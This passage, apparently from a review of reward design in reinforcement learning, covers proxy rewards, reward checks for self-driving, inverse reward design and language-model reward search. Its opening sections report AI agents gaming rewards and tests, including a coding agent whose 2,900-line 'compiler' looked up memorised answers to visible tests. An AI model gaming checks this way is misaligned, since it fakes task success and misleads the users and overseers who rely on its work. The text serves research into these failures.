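Later studies confirm that faulty rewards lead to bad behaviour, but they don't show that larger models always make it worse. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reproduced reward hacking in the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks. With language models, greater ability often reduces the problem. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small text parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run tests that each checked one feature,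 but they couldn't see a second set that combined the features, as a real user would.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many of their programs failed the hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates was smaller for stronger models and larger for longer programs. The 90th percentile of this gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that just looked up memorised answers to the visible tests.

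Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking. But a weak model may also fail the hidden tests because it can't make the features work together, which would exaggerate the advantage of strong models. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found less hacking in larger models, though the largest, with 32 billion parameters, still had a hacking rate of 11.9% under an improved reward. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five current models in text games, and most hacked more often as the games got harder.

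One likely reason for the difference is that Pan and colleagues' agents got information about their task only from the proxy reward. A coding agent also reads a description of what the user wants, and a stronger model interprets that description more accurately. Greater ability can therefore help an agent follow instructions as well as exploit a reward.

Pan and colleagues warn that sudden drops in the true reward come with little notice. *SimHack* (2026) tries to predict, before training starts, when hacking will become detectable. Its predictions tracked how this onset shifted with model size, learning rate and prompt order. The paper recommends the method mainly for predicting onset and comparing the risks of different training set-ups, not as an exact substitute for full training.

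### Why a good correlation is not enough

Pan and colleagues found reward hacking even where the proxy reward and the true reward had a strong positive correlation, so a designer can't rule out a bad proxy by checking that the two rise and fall together.

Laidlaw and colleagues point out that designers choose a proxy with ordinary behaviour in mind. Among human drivers, for example, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. Training can then lead the agent to behaviour the designer never imagined, such as parking on the ramp, where that correlation breaks down. They define reward hacking as occurring when a proxy correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as normal human driving, but optimising the proxy produces less true reward than the base policy did. Their remedy is to penalise the agent for visiting different states from those the base policy visits. The penalty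 must be larger when the correlation is weaker.

Even a very close proxy can mislead. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* defines two rewards as "unhackable" if no change of policy can raise the expected return under one while lowering it under the other. Across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant or they are rescaled copies of the same reward.

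For example, suppose the delivery robot's true reward is 10 per parcel minus 1 per minute of driving, but the proxy subtracts 2 per minute instead. If a change of policy makes the robot deliver 0.15 fewer parcels and drive one minute less per day on average, the true return falls by 0.5 while the proxy return rises by 0.5. Almost any proxy can mislead in this way, so the designer needs to know how badly and in which situations.

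### Eight checks on a reward function

Finding faults in a reward function by training an agent takes a lot of time and computation, and some faults appear only once the agent is capable enough to exploit them. Knox and colleagues therefore propose eight checks, most of which a designer can make without training an agent. They applied the checks to 19 papers about reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They examined the reward functions from ten of these papers in detail, usually with help from the papers' authors.

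| Check | Sign of trouble | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward encourages a way of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19 papers, and arguably 2 more |
| Order of preference | A trajectory that people agree is worse has a higher return | 7 of the 9 rewards that allowed the test |
| Indifference point | The reward accepts more risk than people would | All 9 |
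| Learnable loophole | Trained agents have a bad habit that the reward encourages | One mild case |
| Missing attribute | Something people care about has no effect on the reward | Not counted |
| Redundant attribute | Two terms count the same outcome | Not counted |
| Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward until agents behaved well | All 8 whose authors described the process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits the reward, discount factor, time step or conditions for ending an episode | 9 of 10 papers |

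Failing any of the first four checks shows that the reward has a fault. Failing one of the others is only a warning.

Knox and colleagues closely examined eight shaped rewards for driving, and none came with a statement of which part was shaping and which was the true reward. The shaping encouraged habits such as staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, or never changing lanes. Each habit is usually good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

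To check whether the rewards ranked outcomes as people do, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Anyone would choose staying parked over a certain crash, but the crash had the higher return under seven of the nine rewards. This can easily happen when a reward gives points for progress. If a car gets 10 points per kilometre and loses 20 for a crash, crashing after 5 km has a return of 30, while staying parked has a return of 0.

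To check for loopholes, the designer takes a trajectory in which a trained agent shows an undesirable habit, changes it just enough to remove the habit, and compares the two returns. If the original has the higher return, the reward encourages the habit. In the boat race, the designer would compare the score for circling in the lagoon with the score for leaving it and finishing the course.

Missing and redundant attributes are harder to spot because the designer has to think about what each term measures. A driving reward that leaves out passenger comfort permits violent acceleration. A reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs counts damage to the car twice. Collisions also hurt people and repairs also cover ordinary wear, so the designer has to keep both penalties and remove the damage from one of them.

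### How many crashes is a trip worth?

The two rewards that ranked the crash below staying parked could still allow far too much risk. Knox and colleagues measure how much by calculating the break-even point that the continuity axiom guarantees.

Suppose a successful trip of 10 km has a return of 100, staying parked has a return of 0, and a crash halfway has a return of −1,000. If p is the probability of success, driving and staying parked are equally good when

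100p − 1,000(1 − p) = 0

so p = 10/11, or ten successful trips for each crash. The ten trips cover 100 km and the failed one covers 5 km. Under this reward, then, driving is worthwhile for any car that crashes less than once per 105 km.

If the designer would accept one crash per 500,000 km, the penalty has to be about −5 million. The calculation is useful because a penalty of only −1,000 already looks severe next to a reward of 100.

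Knox and colleagues compared nine rewards with estimates of how often American drivers crash, including a rough estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest reward made driving worthwhile for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. One of the nine came from a racing game, so real-world standards don't apply to it. The human figures are also rough and count only collisions reported to the police, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of 2,000 for the strictest reward to require safer driving than the drunk teenager's.

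One objection is that realistic penalties would prevent an agent from learning to drive. Suppose an untrained car crashes on half its trips. With the returns above, driving has an expected return of 50 − 500 = −450, so the agent learns to stay parked and never gets the practice it needs. With a penalty of only 50, the expected return is 50 − 25 = 25, and the agent keeps driving.

Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can give the agent a better starting policy, or can begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. In the second case, the small penalty is a temporary shaping reward. They also point out that a penalty small enough for a beginner is too small once the agent drives well. If a car improves from one crash in 100 trips to one in 1,000, its expected return rises by only 1.35 with a penalty of 50, but by 9.9 with a penalty of 1,000. The objection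 therefore supports using a low penalty only early in training.

### Trial and error

The designers of the driving rewards mostly tuned them by hand. They trained an agent, looked at its behaviour, changed the weights and tried again. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function this way.

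To see how well it works, they asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, from advanced undergraduates to a postdoctoral researcher, to write a reward for a small grid world. The agent has 200 steps and should be hungry for as few of them as possible. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

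The simplest correct reward is 1 when the agent is fed and 0 when it is hungry, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Even so, 97% of the participants added shaping. 53% submitted a reward that failed to encode the task in at least one layout of the grid. Most of these rewards worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners but not when they were in opposite corners.

One participant's reward shows how this happens.

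| | Not thirsty | Thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Fed | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hungry | 0.5 | −0.05 |

Each number seems sensible, since it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty and worst to be both. But an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.5 at every step without ever eating. Suppose a trip to the food lets it eat for five steps before it gets thirsty and has to walk back. If the food is three steps away, the trip earns 3 × 0.5 + 5 × 1 − 3 × 0.05 = 6.35 in 11 steps, while staying at the water for 11 steps earns 5.5. If the food is nine steps away, the trip earns 9.05 in 23 steps, while staying at the water earns 11.5, so the agent gets more reward by going hungry.

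Booth and colleagues trace most of the invalid rewards to this way of thinking. They recorded what participants said as they worked, and 83% set the rewards by judging how good each state was by itself. Only 30% mentioned that the agent would add the rewards up. The participant who wrote the reward above was among that 30%, and had even said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty could keep the agent at the water.

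Trial and error can also fit a reward too closely to one learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easiest layout. They trained three standard algorithms on every reward these participants had tried. For 15 of the 22, at least one algorithm did much better with a reward the participant had discarded than with the one they submitted. This is a fairly strict test, because a participant could fail it even if the submitted reward worked well with the other two algorithms.

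A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. Booth and colleagues tried nine values between −1 and 1 for each of the four numbers and removed the obviously wrong rewards, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained agents on each one with different discount factors and learning rates, and ranked the reward functions by how long the agents stayed fed during training. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

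| Settings compared | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Discount factor of 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor of 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor of 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate of 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |

Knowing which rewards worked best in one setting barely helped predict which would work best in another. The rankings of 107 of the participants' own rewards were also mostly unrelated across four algorithms. For two of those algorithms, the best of the 107 was simply a reward of 1 for being fed.

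These results come from a single small grid world. The ranking also measures performance over all of training, so a reward can score badly because the agent learns slowly from it, even if the agent would eventually do well. But a designer who stops each trial after an hour has the same problem, and can easily mistake a reward that suits the current settings for one that describes the task.

Knox and colleagues still see two proper uses for trial and error in reward design. Designers can use it to tune a shaping reward if they keep that reward separate from the true one, since shaping is part of the learning method rather than the task. They can also revise the true reward when they learn from an agent's behaviour that they had misunderstood what they wanted.

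### Comparing a reward with people's rankings

A designer who wants to avoid judging a reward by the agents it produces can instead ask people to rank some trajectories and see whether the returns come out in the same order. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this comparison into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It applies Kendall's tau to pairs of trajectories:

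(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement.

In their example, a successful drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A fourth option, a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash, has an expected return of 9 − 5 = 4. The reward therefore ranks the gamble above staying parked, while a person would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

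Raising the crash penalty from 50 to 91 would correct the order and give a perfect score. But the reward would still favour driving with a 5% chance of a crash, since 9.5 − 4.55 is above zero. The score covers only the options that the person ranked, so those options need to include the risks and shortcuts that an agent might find. The score also treats all reversed pairs alike. A reward that put staying parked above a successful drive, and got the other five pairs right, would also score 0.67, even though the car would never move.

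Unimportant differences between reward functions don't affect the coefficient. It stays the same if all the rewards are multiplied by a positive number. It also stays the same under potential-based shaping, provided the trajectories in each pair start from the same state or the same distribution of starting states.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who repeatedly chose between two rewards for the same hunger-and-thirst task. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it, and they found the work less demanding when they had it. However, the "expert" ranking behind the coefficient came from the task metric, which the researchers also used to decide which reward was better. The study therefore shows that people can make good use of an accurate ranking, but not that a real expert would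 provide one.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Eleven practitioners set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that should touch down between two flags. One of the researchers had watched pairs of video clips and chosen the better landing in each. All eleven practitioners could see the returns their weights gave these landings, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the rewards from these six reached the landing pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five.

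The difference is statistically significant, but the groups are tiny. The standard error for the group of five was also 20 percentage points, which implies that one person's reward worked almost perfectly and the other four people's rewards hardly worked at all. The coefficient reduced the reported workload by 30%, but participants who saw it still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for the others.

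People's rankings can also help to locate a fault. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that trains an agent on the designer's reward, then asks people to compare its trajectories with those of a safe reference policy. If an answer contradicts the reward, the method mainly lowers the reward for steps in the worse trajectory rather than raising it for steps in the better one. In the boat race, it would take points away from circling. This suits the many cases in which the original reward is too high for some behaviour. In tests that included Pan and colleagues' tasks, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, although a program simulated the human answers.

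### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A designer who already trusts one reward may want to know whether another, perhaps simpler or faster to compute, is equivalent to it. Comparing their values step by step can't settle this. On the delivery robot's short route, the original rewards were −1, −1 and 10, and the shaped ones were 0.2, 0.1 and 11. Every value is different, but the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

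A distance that Adam Gleave and colleagues published in 2021 deals with this in two steps. It first converts each reward into a standard form that is the same for all versions that differ only by potential-based shaping. It then calculates the correlation, ρ, between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is

√[(1 − ρ)/2]

which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't affect a correlation, so it doesn't affect the distance either.

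The result depends heavily on which transitions the designer includes. Suppose two driving rewards are identical in standard form, except that only one subtracts 100 for a crash. On ordinary steps, both have a standard deviation of 1. If one transition in 10,000 is a crash, the correlation is about 0.71 and the distance is 0.38. If one in a million is a crash, the correlation is 0.995 and the distance is 0.05, even though one of the rewards still ignores crashes.

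The original method also averages over transitions that could never happen, such as a car jumping across town in one step. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* uses a model of the environment to focus the comparison on realistic transitions.

Muslimani and colleagues (2025) point out that these distances need a true reward to compare with, which the designer of a new task doesn't have. Their coefficient can compare a reward function against a ranking from either a person or a second reward function.

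## Can a reward function be inferred or written by a machine?

A designer who cannot write down the right reward may still be able to demonstrate the task. Inverse reinforcement learning takes the demonstrated policy, assumes it is the best one, and looks for a reward function that would make it so. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and looks for the best policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the inverse problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They thought it could be used to learn a skill from an expert or to find out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising.

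A policy copied from a demonstrator's actions gives no guidance in situations that the demonstrator never met, though copying would be simpler than inferring a reward function. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues that a reward function describes what someone wants more compactly and transfers better to another agent, even one whose environment has some additional states.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

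Suppose the delivery robot has no parcel and can be either in the corridor or at its charging dock. At each step it can stay or move to the other place. An observer sees that it always goes to the dock and stays there. If the reward depends only on where the robot is, and γ = 0.9, the values under this policy are

V(dock) = R(dock) / (1 − 0.9) = 10 × R(dock)

V(corridor) = R(corridor) + 0.9 × 10 × R(dock)

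The observed policy is optimal if no other action leads to a state with a higher value, a condition that Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives from the Bellman equation. Here V(dock) must be at least V(corridor), which simplifies to

R(dock) ≥ R(corridor)

A reward of 1 at the dock and 0 in the corridor meets this condition, but so do rewards of 0 and −1, or 500 and 3. A reward of zero everywhere also meets it, because it makes every policy optimal. In lecture slides with the same title, Martin notes that multiplying a reward or adding shaping also leaves the behaviour it explains unchanged.

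The choice among these rewards matters once the robot moves to another building. Suppose the new building has a lobby, and the designer gives a reward of 0.5 for being there. With 1 for the dock and 0 for the corridor, the robot still goes to the dock. With 0 for the dock and −1 for the corridor, it goes to the lobby, although both rewards fit the demonstrations perfectly.

The observer needs a further assumption to choose among the candidates. Maximum-margin methods look for the reward that makes the observed actions better than the alternatives by as much as possible. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, these methods assign 1 to the dock and −1 to the corridor. This rules out the zero reward, but the demonstrations don't show that the difference is so large. An observer who prefers sparse rewards would set one of the two numbers to zero, but could not tell which one.

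Maximum-entropy methods assume that the demonstrator is imperfect and picks each trajectory with a probability proportional to e^(return). With two routes, this is the same formula that links scores to choices in a reward model. An observer who sees the short route taken three times out of four would infer that its return is 1.10 higher. Mistakes therefore give information about the reward, and the zero reward no longer fits because it predicts an even split. The method still can't rule out shaping rewards, since they raise both returns by the same amount. It also can't distinguish a demonstrator who is nearly indifferent between the routes from one who often takes a wrong turn.

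### The written reward as evidence

Designers usually write a reward function, and it usually works where they tested it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a robot treat this written reward as evidence about the true reward, not as its definition. In their example, Alice builds a robot to reach a target quickly over dirt paths and lawns, avoiding grass where possible. She doesn't think about lava, so when the robot later comes across some, its reward function returns an arbitrary number and the robot may drive straight in.

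Their method assumes that Alice chose a reward that produces good behaviour in her training environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β × true return of the resulting behaviour in training)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible true reward.

Suppose that in training a direct path takes 4 steps and crosses 3 squares of grass, while a dirt path takes 8 steps. Each step gives a reward of −1. Under Alice's reward, the robot takes the dirt path. For simplicity, assume that the true penalty for a square of grass is either 0 or 2, that Alice could have written a reward leading to either path, and that β = 1.

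| True penalty for grass | Return of direct path | Return of dirt path | Chance that Alice's reward leads to the dirt path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −8 | 1.8% |
| 2 | −10 | −8 | 88% |

If both penalties seemed equally likely beforehand, the robot should now be 98% sure that the penalty is 2.

The robot has learned nothing about lava, because there was none in training. Any value for lava gives the same returns in training, so Alice's choice gives no evidence for one value over another. Suppose the robot considers +50 and −50 equally likely, and it can now take either a 4-step path that crosses one square of lava or a 10-step detour.

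| True value of a lava square | Return through the lava | Return of the detour |
|---|---|---|
| +50 | 46 | −10 |
| −50 | −54 | −10 |
| Average | −4 | −10 |

A robot that plans for the average drives through the lava, as it would if it took Alice's reward literally and that reward happened to give lava a zero. To avoid the lava, the robot has to be cautious as well as uncertain. If it compares the worst cases, −54 for the lava and −10 for the detour, it takes the detour. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to make a robot cautious, such as maximising the worst-case reward for each state or each whole trajectory. But a cautious robot would also detour around a harmless new kind of paving.

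The full calculation takes a lot of computation because it must solve a planning problem for every reward that Alice could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also use an approximation. The robot computes how it would behave in training under Alice's reward, treats the result as β demonstrations of that behaviour, and applies maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. In small grid worlds, their robots avoided lava much better than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had only raw sensor features and no lava detector.

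### One environment at a time

The same idea can make a designer's work easier. Normally one reward has to work in every training environment, so a change that corrects the robot in one room may spoil its behaviour in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) presents a method in which the designer writes a separate reward for each environment. In a room without a vase, for example, the designer can ignore the weight on vases. The method treats each reward as separate evidence about one true reward, which it estimates by multiplying the probabilities.

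Ratner and colleagues tested designing a separate reward for each environment with 30 people on a grid world and 60 people on a simulated robot arm that had to keep its distance from a person, a vase and a table. The separate rewards took 51.4% less time to design, on average, than one reward for all environments. They also led to 69.8% less regret in new environments, where regret is the true reward lost by not behaving optimally. Some of these gains could have come from the statistical inference rather than from dividing the work, but the separate rewards still gave significantly lower regret when the researchers applied similar inference to the single reward.

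The advantage depends on how the task is divided. It was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types, and it mostly disappeared when each contained two or all five. The time saving was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. The participants also saw the trajectory they had to reproduce, whereas a real designer must first decide what the robot should do.

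The designer still has to think of the right environments. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the machine proposes them, choosing the one that should most reduce uncertainty about the true reward. In a simplified driving task, it tended to propose environments where the current reward failed, and the car's behaviour in new environments improved faster. The method can find a hazard such as lava only if the environments it searches include one.

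### A language model in the loop

Most designers arrive at a reward by trial and error, and a language model can take over the writing and revising. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a task description and the relevant parts of the simulator's code, but no existing reward. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions as short programs. A standard algorithm trained a policy on each, and a task metric scored the policies. GPT-4 then received the best reward, with a record of how each term's value had changed during training, and wrote 16 revisions. A revision might change a weight, rewrite a term or add one. A full search of five rounds trained up to 80 policies.

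Eureka's rewards matched or beat those of human experts on 24 of 29 simulated robot tasks (83%). Eureka picked its rewards using the same metric as this comparison, which gave it an advantage, but the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the human rewards.

A person still has to supply the metric that defines the task. For the 20 tasks with two robot hands, the metric was 1 for success and 0 for failure. Eureka automated the shaping by turning this sparse measure into a dense reward that an agent could learn from.

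*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that doesn't use the benchmark's score. A vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, splits the instruction into subtasks and writes the reward functions. After training, the model evaluates videos of each policy, scoring every subtask from 0 to 1 and explaining what went wrong. The reward function with the highest average score goes into the next round.

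In one task, a humanoid robot had to stand behind a package, keep contact and push it to a target. Eureka's reward led the robot to throw the package. An early reward from the Reward Design Agent led it to lean on the package with its torso. The model detected that the hands were hardly touching the package, and multiplied the reward for forward motion by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. If the scores are 0.8 and 0.1, the robot gets a tenth of the reward for moving the package. The policy had already reached full success in an early round, when it scored about 0.30 for alignment with the instruction. Further revisions raised the alignment score to 0.68.

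Across four humanoid tasks, the new method averaged 0.70 on alignment and Eureka averaged 0.47, though the new method's success was slightly lower. GPT-4.1 scored the alignment of rewards that another vision-language model had selected by a similar test, so the scores would not reveal mistakes that both models make.

### Comparing the methods

Papers in this field use different language models, tasks and learning algorithms, which makes their results hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, introduces BIRD, a benchmark that compares six published methods in one framework, including Eureka and the Reward Design Agent, on 21 simulated robot tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward function, and each search trained 40 policies, except for one method that trained about a tenth as many.

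REvolve, which keeps a population of reward functions instead of only the best one, did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and the Reward Design Agent did best on the fourth. None of the other methods consistently beat the rest.

The researchers then switched 30 individual design choices on, one at a time, in up to three of the methods. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy that earned the most under its own reward, instead of the last version
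- giving the language model a summary of the results
- ranking candidates by task success
- showing the language model the last four turns of its work.

With 30 tests at the usual 95% level, about one choice would look helpful by chance, so the four that did are probably not all accidents. The other 26 may still help on particular tasks, since the tests covered only nine.

Simple choices also worked well together. Starting from the Reward Design Agent, the researchers tried 24 configurations on four tasks and stopped at one that scored 0.21 higher. Over all 21 tasks, this method ranked second and a variant that sees the benchmark's signal ranked first. Both kept these ranks when the researchers left out the tasks used for development.

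More rounds of revision did not bring the rewards closer to the human-written reference reward that comes with each task. On ten tasks with a robot arm, the distance between the two, by Gleave and colleagues' measure, started at 0.2 to 0.3 and rose slightly over five rounds. Random rewards were at a distance of 0.65. Rewards closer to the reference did not train better policies. The search was finding rewards that suited the learner, much as people do when they tune a reward by trial and error.

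### What two raters can show

Two of BIRD's authors also watched 257 video clips of trained policies and rated each for task completion and how natural the behaviour looked. The table gives the correlation between their completion ratings and the benchmark scores.

| Group of tasks | Clips | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 79 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo (simple moving robots) | 41 | 0.57 |
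| Assistax (helping a patient) | 70 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 67 | 0.26 |

Nine of the 67 HumanoidBench policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural; the robots flailed as they moved forward. In Assistax, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

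The study is strong evidence that an agent can score highly while behaving in ways nobody asked for. This conclusion hardly depends on the raters, because the researchers also wrote two simple programs by hand that earned a comparable reference reward. One makes the agent hop facing backwards, and the other makes it rock in place. The problem is therefore at least partly in the human-written reference reward, which most of the methods used to rank their candidates on these tasks.

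The study can't show how common the problem is. The researchers chose clips to cover a range of scores, so nine in 67 is not a failure rate, and only two tasks came from HumanoidBench. All the clips came from automated methods, so there is no comparison with policies trained on human-written rewards. The raters did not know which method had produced a clip, but they knew the purpose of the study. They also agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83), and those correlations come from only 17 and 24 shared clips. But on HumanoidBench they gave the lowest naturalness score in 70 of 73 ratings.

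A model that judges videos may not solve the problem, because a camera can't show contact force and speed is hard to estimate from a clumsy gait. On high-scoring policies, Claude Opus 5's ratings differed from the benchmark score by 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. Some of those differences may come from faults in the benchmark. But if the judge is less reliable on good policies, a search that depends on it will have trouble improving them.

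### Asking about imagined trajectories

All these loops have to train policies and run them, which is slow in a simulator that needs a lot of computation and can be dangerous in the real world. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes EARS, a method that doesn't need to train or run policies. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, first jointly choose a few measurable features and a plausible range for each. EARS then draws totals from these ranges to describe two imagined outcomes and gets a judgment of which is better.

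For example, suppose the task is to set pandemic restrictions, and the features are critical cases and days of strict lockdown. Someone prefers 200 cases and 60 days to 500 cases and 20 days. If c is the penalty per case and d the penalty per day, then

200c + 60d < 500c + 20d

so d is less than 7.5c. If the same person prefers 500 cases and 20 days to 300 cases and 60 days, d must be more than 5c. Two answers have placed the cost of a strict day between 5 and 7.5 cases. To save questions, EARS picks pairs on which the remaining possible weights disagree strongly.

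Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and traffic control, with two true rewards for each. In the most practical test, a language model read a realistic description of the goals and then answered the questions. For comparison, a language model wrote the reward directly from the same description. Each score is the trajectory alignment coefficient between a reward and the true one.

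| True reward | Written directly | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, first | −0.37 | −0.43 |
| Pandemic, second | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Insulin, first | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Insulin, second | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Traffic, first | 0.27 | −0.03 |
| Traffic, second | 0.94 | 0.95 |

EARS was far better in one case and clearly worse in another, and the other differences are small given that the results are averages over three runs. For the first pandemic reward, both methods ranked more pairs of trajectories wrongly than correctly. With a more detailed description, based on the code of the true reward, EARS did better in five of the six cases.

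It did better still when the answers were based on the true reward. The true reward can't score imagined totals directly, so the researchers took the answers from a model fitted to its rankings of 500 real trajectories. They later used the same 500 trajectories as the test, which probably inflates the result. They also did not train agents on the finished rewards, so the scores don't show whether an agent would find a way to exploit them. People have not answered the questions yet either, and they may find it hard to compare two outcomes that could never happen.
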